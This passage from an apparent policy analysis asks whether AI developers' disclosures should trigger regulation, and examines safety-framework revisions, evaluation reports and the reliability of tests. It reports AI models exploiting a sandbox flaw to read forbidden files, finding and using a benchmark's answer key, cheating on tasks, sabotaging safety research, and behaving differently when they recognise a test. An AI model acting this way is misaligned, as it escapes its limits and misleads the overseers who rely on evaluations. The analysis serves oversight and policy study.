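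Ball and Ramakrishnan still reject a trigger based on dangerous capabilities. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and a law that depended on finding them would give developers a reason not to look. In a footnote, however, they say a trigger might be reasonable for a model that clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft and apply it cautiously. Astra's working exploits come close to that standard, but Anthropic's uncertain verdict on CB-2 does not. A compute trigger also still has one practical advantage, because developers can estimate compute before training starts but can test for capabilities only once they have a model.

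The remaining argument in favour rests on promises companies have already made. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is guiding a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. The developer must also store the model so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can't do this shouldn't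 deploy the model or even keep it.

By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar ones. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. If the companies think the safeguards are necessary but competition will tempt them to skip them, then a government that enforces the safeguards is only holding the companies to their own standard. He also sees a political advantage, because people needn't agree on when the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon will expect the safeguards to apply soon, and sceptics will expect little more than some testing.

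A company that can rewrite its promise, though, hasn't agreed to a law. Anthropic's change to its commitment to stop shows how much that freedom can matter, and Karnofsky himself suggests that early commitments include escape clauses for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes thresholds that someone might have set in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developer's aims. The post concludes that models have met or nearly met those thresholds and that companies should therefore pause. Companies haven't paused, and have agreed only to extra safeguards at levels that they define and can later revise. Still, a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary would find it awkward to argue that a legal duty to maintain it is unreasonable.

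### Promotion and regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry or a single company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a state regulatory "frenzy" that he said was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

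His reasoning depends on the claims that frightening statements create demand for regulation and that the richest companies can comply with it most easily. If both are true, a leading developer gains from frightening people, and officials should be wary of using its warnings as grounds for new rules.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) responded more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that the company worked with tens of thousands of startups and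 had no reason to harm its own customers.

In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities (Quartz, 2026). The exemption is a good answer to concerns about startups, but a less convincing one to concerns about larger rivals and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The rule could burden open-weight developers more, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, argues that Anthropic's business depends on closed models and that open-weight ones threaten it. Even if that is true, the testing rule may still be sensible, because a company's profit from a rule helps explain why it supports the rule but doesn't show whether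 the models are dangerous.

Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, renewed the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker in a post, writing that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it contains, and that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Sacks then called the idea of a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices where drivers queue for licences. Kahn, who reported the exchange, thought Sacks had offered a false choice. He pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they must follow food safety rules. The comparison favours regulation, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and the frontier already has few competitors.

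People who favour regulation worry about capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports Calvin's criticism that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and didn't contain everything it wanted. Mowshowitz quotes this reply but was not persuaded by it. If the critics are right,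 Anthropic's influence could produce rules that are too weak for the danger, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks feared.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes Sacks as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about" but had been "hyped up" beyond the evidence. If a company may be exaggerating, officials have a reason to check its claims themselves.

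### Uncertainty, fairness and government skill

Another problem is that a trigger based on precautionary designations could apply to nearly every advanced model. When a developer says "We cannot rule it out", it means that its tests didn't settle whether the model has a dangerous capability. Karnofsky thinks that developers will probably never be able to rule one out completely, since better prompting, new tools or further training might bring it out. A careful company could therefore make the same statement about almost any advanced model.

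Guha and colleagues offer a cautionary example from 2010, when a company head announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would create plagues at home. The predicted disasters didn't happen, and a later Wilson Center study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics.

The comparison has limits, because a developer usually has some evidence when it makes a precautionary designation. With Astra, OpenAI reported working attacks 25 days after its first warning, though this is only one case and OpenAI judged it itself. The limits of testing are also a reason to act before a finding is certain. Karnofsky explains that most tests are easier than the real task, so they can show that a model is far from having a dangerous capability but can't prove that it has one. He therefore recommends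 a buffer, with safeguards applying once tests suggest that the capability is near.

A trigger tied to disclosures could also be unfair, whether or not it led companies to disclose less. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes the results would face inspectors, while a rival that tests little and says nothing would not, even if its model were more dangerous. Officials could reduce the unfairness by treating one company's warning as evidence about the technology in general. After the Astra designation, for example, they could have asked every frontier developer with a model of similar ability how it had tested for the same attacks and what it had found.

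Governments may also lack the skill to use what they learn. Guha and colleagues wrote that no American agency was well placed or well resourced to audit AI systems, and that it is notoriously hard to make sure private auditors are independent and accurate. They warned that poor rules could be only for show or could backfire. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepts part of this objection, writing that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both ineffective and burdensome. For that reason, Anthropic at first supported laws that required only transparency. The suspension of Fable 5 may be an example of what the objectors fear, if Anthropic is right that the problems behind it were minor and already known.

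Guha and colleagues still see a role for government. They favour adverse-event reporting, which would narrow the gap between what companies and officials know, and they want governments to explore ways of overseeing outside auditors. They advise against a new super-agency for AI. Some officials already have relevant skills, including the government testers who found jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. But an agency without such people could easily misread a company's answers or accept them without checking.

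### The lead over China

Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation and Republicans in Congress have done little to legislate. Sacks has given the fullest version of the argument that stronger oversight would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. He argues that American security depends on staying ahead, that government testing would leave models waiting in long queues, and that China would not adopt the same constraints.

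Amodei agrees with part of this. He writes in his November essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he calls a pause in development both infeasible and undesirable. But in his 2025 statement he argued that selling American chips to China was a much greater threat to the lead than a state law covering only the largest companies.

Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. Neither comparison fully answers Sacks. China's labelling rules don't show that it would delay a powerful model, and a nuclear stockpile, unlike a frontier model, doesn't need replacing every few months.

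It matters more that some kinds of oversight take longer than others. A company can answer written questions without delaying a release. An inspection of its security might even protect the American lead, since a foreign government that stole a model's weights could run the model without its developer's precautions. The administration also doesn't seem to oppose every intervention. In June it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is far more drastic than asking for information. Democrats will test its general opposition to regulation when they take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the president can veto their bills.

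### When a warning supports an inquiry but not a halt

How much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do. Let *p* be the probability that a reported danger is real, *H* the harm a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would amount to $10 billion. A halt costing $500 million would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were above 5%. For an inquiry costing $1 million, the threshold would be 0.01% if it always led officials to prevent the harm, or 0.02% if it did so half the time. This calculation doesn't account for timing. If the harm could arrive within days, an inquiry might finish too late.

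The developer's superior knowledge and its willingness to issue a warning against its own interest are both good reasons for an inquiry, as is a precautionary designation. None of these is enough for a halt, which also depends on how well the safeguards work and how much risk the model adds to what attackers can already do. If-then commitments support a stronger measure, a binding duty to maintain the promised safeguards. They would justify a halt only if those safeguards were missing and the company had agreed not to proceed without them. A capability finding could contribute to the case for a halt if outsiders had confirmed it and there was also evidence that the safeguards were weak.

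Most of the objections are strongest against a halt. An unskilled agency does less damage by asking a poor question than by banning a useful product, and a short inquiry barely affects the race with China. The exception is the objection that oversight is unfair to candid companies. Even an inquiry takes up their time and attracts bad publicity, which is unfair unless officials question their rivals too.

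### Oversight that doesn't wait for a warning

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, whether a company is regulated would not depend on what it discloses. Their "entity-based regulation" would apply to a company as a whole, not to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. A high threshold would leave out startups, and they counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

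Their main reason is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a company's work safe. A highly capable model that knows nothing about dangerous biology might become a threat when combined with a weaker model that does. A rule about individual models could miss all of these. Companies also change more slowly than their products, and legislators can track a company's spending more easily than advances in training methods.

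Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, since it keeps changing its models and must keep defending them against new attacks. American law regulates medicines one product at a time, partly because a drug that has already shipped doesn't usually become riskier through something its maker does later. But it regulates many financial companies as companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

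Disclosure would still matter under this system, but as a result of oversight rather than a trigger for it. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and how it had looked for them. It might also have to report any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable. The law wouldn't need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, which is a problem for rules based on releases.

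The paper considers two objections. A company might split itself into smaller entities to stay below the spending threshold, but courts already have ways to treat such entities as one company, and evasion would be obvious among so few companies. The more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities might spread to cheaper models made by companies that the law doesn't cover. The paper acknowledges that it has no very good answer to this, though it suggests investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

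The spending threshold determines which companies are under oversight, but not what should happen when one of them reports something alarming. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave this open, mentioning possibilities from transparency duties to the continuous inspection that nuclear plants face. A disclosure trigger could therefore work within their system. Companies above the threshold would report routinely, and a serious finding would bring in inspectors. A company couldn't avoid oversight by staying silent, although it could still leave things out of its reports.

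Oversight wouldn't depend on a company's warning under Amodei's recent proposals either. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft, whose designs officials examine without waiting for the maker to report a fault. He called for mandatory testing and auditing, with powers to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards. In a November essay he also proposed evaluators based inside companies, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of frontier development.

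### How much evidence should policy require?

Regulating companies before they report a danger means acting on incomplete evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evidence irreplaceable but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people find, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals for this purpose and conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more.

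Other researchers have embraced the term "evidence-based". Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* in 2025, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites it. Researchers can call for evidence-based policy without calling for delay. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described a 2024 paper on the subject whose authors wanted governments to prepare a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. It also resembles a disclosure trigger, except that the evidence could come from anyone.

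The two approaches differ most over what to do while the evidence is missing. A blueprint lets a government wait for a stated condition before acting, which works only if someone is looking for that condition and will report it. Casper and colleagues want governments to make sure that this monitoring and reporting happens. More cautious writers support them on this. Guha and colleagues favour adverse-event reporting, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of early regulation is probably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. A duty to gather and report evidence therefore has much broader support than a power to restrict models.

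The comparison with tobacco only partly fits AI. Cigarette makers publicly denied that their product was dangerous, while frontier developers often warn about theirs. But developers also decide which records to release. According to California, OpenAI withheld details of its incidents even under subpoena. A government that needs strong evidence before it can demand a company's records may never be able to act if that evidence is in the records.

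## How complete and reliable are the disclosures?

A developer's disclosure can mislead officials by leaving something out, by making the facts sound more reassuring than they are, or by faithfully reporting a test result that is wrong. The difference matters to anyone designing a trigger for stronger oversight, because penalties for concealment won't fix faulty tests, and companies could still withhold the results of better ones. Intent is rarely clear from the documents, though, so it is sometimes hard to tell a self-serving choice from a mistake.

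### What developers leave out

Omissions are usually hard to count because outsiders can't see what a company left out. Safety frameworks are an exception, since companies publish both the old and new versions, so anyone can compare the actual changes with the ones the company announced.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The collection holds 43 versions, along with the companies' changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven of the twelve companies had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The commitments ranged in strength from "must" to "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or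 what would follow from a test result.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. The strict measure counts a change as silent unless the company identifies it and its direction, at least for a clear group of commitments. The lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the company doesn't mention it even in general terms. Microsoft, for example, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework in its changelog but didn't say that reviews would go from every six months to every twelve, so that change is silent only on the strict measure.

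xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates come from the other eight pairs. These contain 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. In one case OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. xAI's revisions also included substantial changes. In June 2026 it replaced a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

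Anthropic announced some of the changes in its February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy and made others silently. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model matched one that required its "ASL-3" security standard and the standard wasn't yet in place. Under version 3.0, it promises a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. The company explained this change openly and at length, and Zhu counts it as announced. But 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure, and 27 on the lenient one, even though Anthropic's account of the rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words.

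| Commitment in version 2.2 | What happened to it in version 3.0 | Did Anthropic's account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Yes |
| Delete a model's weights as a security measure | Removed | Yes, as part of a general retreat from such commitments |
| Reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Publish Risk Reports every three to six months | Partly; it gave the new schedule but didn't mention losing the compute test |
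| Keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Removed | No |
| Plan audits of security, including tests by renowned outside experts | Looser wording in a separate compliance document | No |

An official who relied on Anthropic's announcement would have known that the company had dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, but might still have expected a new assessment whenever effective compute rose fourfold. Anthropic had also changed that commitment earlier. In version 1.0, it committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised in some of those circumstances to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account.

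Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If we also count the 173 new commitments, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes, so the study doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings on the strict measure, at 70% against 52%, but on the lenient measure the rates were 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Companies therefore seem about equally willing to mention both kinds of change, but more precise about the ones that reflect well on them. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, noting that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

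A bigger limit is that language models did most of the coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass and other Claude models checked it, although Anthropic's own policies were among the documents. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. On whether a company had announced a change, two of the checking models scored only 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with the final codes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

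The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. Companies therefore seem to fail to clearly identify between half and two-thirds of the material changes to their frameworks. We can't say whether that is unusually bad, because Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries.

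The frameworks were also vague to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an unrealistic standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

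These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so its 34% score is for a version that no longer applies.

Wider disclosure looks patchy too. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The fall is hard to interpret because the team also added indicators, made several existing ones more demanding and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not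 in 2025.

An overall transparency score isn't a good measure of whether officials would hear about a danger. The index gives credit for information about energy use and the people who label training data, but this information has little to do with whether a model can build a cyberweapon. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, similarly warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when the score measures only the documentation.

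The index found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. OpenAI worried about this kind of overlap when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Outsiders can't easily check for it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so questioning the model may not reveal what was in its training data.

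The largest omission may concern models that developers use internally. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on them. They suggest that developers disclose, for example, how long such models run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. A company might reasonably keep some of this information from its competitors. But if a developer publishes nothing about a dangerous model until its release, oversight triggered by system cards can't begin before then.

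### Do the results support the reassuring conclusions?

Developers can make a change look favourable through their choice of verb. One of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds used to refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to acceleration from historical rates. According to Zhu, the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, although it had removed the only number from this one.

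*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) looks at reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argues that the test results mostly don't justify the companies' conclusions. The companies usually failed to explain why results that often seemed strong, especially in biology, showed that a model was safe.

OpenAI didn't explain how it moved from o3's scores on biological tests to its conclusion about the model's risk, or which scores would have changed that conclusion. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that o3 had therefore not yet reached the High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test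 was reaching its limit. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a LessWrong post, argues that these results seem to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly don't rule one out. OpenAI may still have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work isn't the same as guiding a novice through it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked this more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Righetti and others helped write. Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, the three authors discussed disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report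 contained an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved the conclusion wrong.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini had beaten them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison makes the results look much more serious, though it is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of at least one test.

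These reports date from spring 2025, and the companies' claims have since changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to Stein-Perlman's post, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards would prevent misuse. The companies are now more candid about capability, but their case for safety depends on the safeguards, which may be harder to assess.

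More recently, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a summary of work by a Norwegian research centre, criticised Anthropic for reporting two of the card's findings about Mythos 5 quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Testers from Britain's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise research into its own safety. It had also become less resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

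The summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a sevenfold increase may matter less than it sounds if the starting rate was very low. The researchers also found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about test material in its training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details.

Developers also publish unflattering results. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. It also wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An official who read only the card's summary judgement on weapons would miss both problems.

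Anthropic rated the sandbox incident as low severity. Developers often grade themselves, and sometimes they use their own models to do it. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. It acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate or underrate the work of another model from the same family, and outsiders can't repeat the ratings without the company's internal records. Zhu also relied on Claude models, but released the documents, the rules and every code so that others can check them.

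The Anthropic figure isn't obviously self-serving, since it might impress investors but could also alarm regulators. But officials can't tell how much of the increase reflects better models and how much depends on what counts as leading a piece of work.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers can rerun many ordinary benchmarks because the questions are public, but when a company reports that experts found its model gave no worrying help with weapons, it may publish only a few paragraphs and no protocol. Their ranking of claims by reproducibility is their own judgement, but Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of the problem. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies evaluated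 the model, yet other researchers still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

Companies often have a good reason for withholding a test, such as not wanting to publish instructions for a weapon. Safeguards can also interfere with honest outside testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5 passed flagged questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Evaluators had to choose between trying to measure Fable 5 by itself and measuring the product customers would get. Most couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

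### When the tests are wrong

Even a candid developer can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI apparently didn't know in June that its agents had entered the Australian Medicare portal, so it probably wasn't hiding this when it said nothing then. More often, the developer runs a test and gets a misleading result.

METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the uncertainty can be. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol sometimes cheated, and its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting cheated tasks as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. Either choice is defensible, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task as intended but may still have shown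 considerable skill.

If a law required an inspection at 40 hours, about a working week, Sol would have exceeded the threshold under two of the three scoring methods and fallen well below it under the third. METR didn't consider the figures robust and had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR is independent of OpenAI, so this uncertainty did not come from a company protecting itself. If METR had published only one of the three figures, readers would not have known how much the result depended on the scoring.

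Other tests make a model look weaker than it is. For o3, OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find faults in laboratory procedures. In the format OpenAI chose, the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its limit and hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of ignoring it.

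Testers can also fail to give a model the tools, prompts or attempts it needs. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that Anthropic got substantially less out of the model than it could have on at least one test, and probably on more. If so, the result is weak evidence that the model couldn't do those tasks.

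A less familiar problem is that models can recognise when someone is testing them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence, much of it from the developers themselves. By interpreting a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models don't always mention this in what they write. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts.

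Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. A model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Training intended to reduce covert behaviour also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

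Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the style of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that it was taking a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and its developer claims the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when it doesn't suspect a test, the real rate is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result seemed to support it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a gap of that size for a current frontier model's scheming.

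Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. One model might behave well in every test-like situation and badly in every realistic one, while another behaves well half the time in both. If a developer averages the results across equal numbers of each situation, both models score 50%. The developer could tell them apart only by comparing results between the two kinds of situation. That comparison may be impossible when a task, such as an elaborate simulated attack, exists only as a test.

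Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). That is mildly reassuring, but the monitoring would also find none if the model hid its abilities successfully.

### Which claims could bear the weight of a trigger?

The reliability of a disclosure depends largely on the kind of claim it makes. A single demonstration is enough to support a developer's report that a model can do something. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat this kind of claim as the one that holds up best when a model recognises that it is being tested. A claim about how often a model misbehaves is weaker. A claim that dangerous behaviour stays below some limit can be the opposite of the truth, because a model may suppress that behaviour when it suspects a test.

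Omission, favourable presentation and weak testing also tend to hide danger more than exaggerate it. A report that a model has a dangerous capability is therefore usually more trustworthy than a report that it doesn't, although cheating or leaked test answers can inflate a score, and a company may want its product to look powerful. Astra's working exploits are strong evidence because neither problem explains them well. Other people can run the code, and two of the flaws were previously unknown, so Astra is unlikely to have found the answers in its training data. A finding like that could reasonably trigger an automatic inspection.

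A precautionary designation needs less support, because a developer that says it can't rule out a capability is more believable when its tests are poor. Officials can learn little from the designation about how dangerous the model is, but it is still a good reason for an inquiry.

A developer's admission of an incident is good evidence that the incident happened. Reported incident totals are much less reliable, and an oversight trigger based on them could reward poor monitoring. A safer law would name a kind of incident that triggers oversight, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission.

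A company's reassuring claims shouldn't be enough to end oversight unless someone outside the company has checked them. Anthropic may well be right that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, but that judgement depends on weaknesses in the model that better testing might show are smaller than they seem. The same caution applies to Astra's high refusal rate on jailbreak prompts. Figures such as Anthropic's 26% for research led by Claude could prompt an inquiry, but writing one into law as a precise threshold would be risky while the company defines and measures it.

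Governments would also need to avoid tying a trigger to a framework that the developer can rewrite. Zhu found 69 material changes to the commitments that specify when companies must test and what counts as crossing a threshold. If a law had referred to whichever version of the framework was current, Google DeepMind could have removed the "2x" from its legal threshold for AI research without legislators voting on the change. A law could instead copy the definition into its own text or refer to a dated version of the framework.

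## Would companies disclose less if disclosure brought regulation?

When frontier developers published their warnings in 2026, no law tied an inspection or a halt to what they reported. If a law did, companies might disclose only what the law required, or not run the tests most likely to produce bad news. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. Their work helps show when such a law would lead companies to disclose less, although AI developers differ from ordinary sellers in ways that change some of the answers.

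### How silence can give a company away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may disclose even bad news when no law requires it, a result economists call unravelling. According to the summary in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the result holds only if a company can prove any true claim about its product.

Suppose five developers have models with risk levels from 1 (the safest) to 5. Everyone knows that all five have tested their models, and none can lie about the result. When a developer says nothing, the regulator assumes that its risk equals the average for the silent developers. If all five are silent, that average is 3. The developer at level 1 looks riskier than it is, so it publishes its result. The remaining four now average 3.5, so the developer at level 2 publishes too. The average then rises to 4, which leads the developer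 at level 3 to publish, and then to 4.5, which leads the developer at level 4 to publish. Only the developer at level 5 is still silent, so the regulator can infer its risk level.

If AI companies behaved like this, officials could treat silence as an admission. But the example depends on three conditions, none of which fully holds for AI: everyone knows that the companies have tested, the companies can prove their results, and the regulator draws the right conclusion from silence.

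### Why silence is often ambiguous

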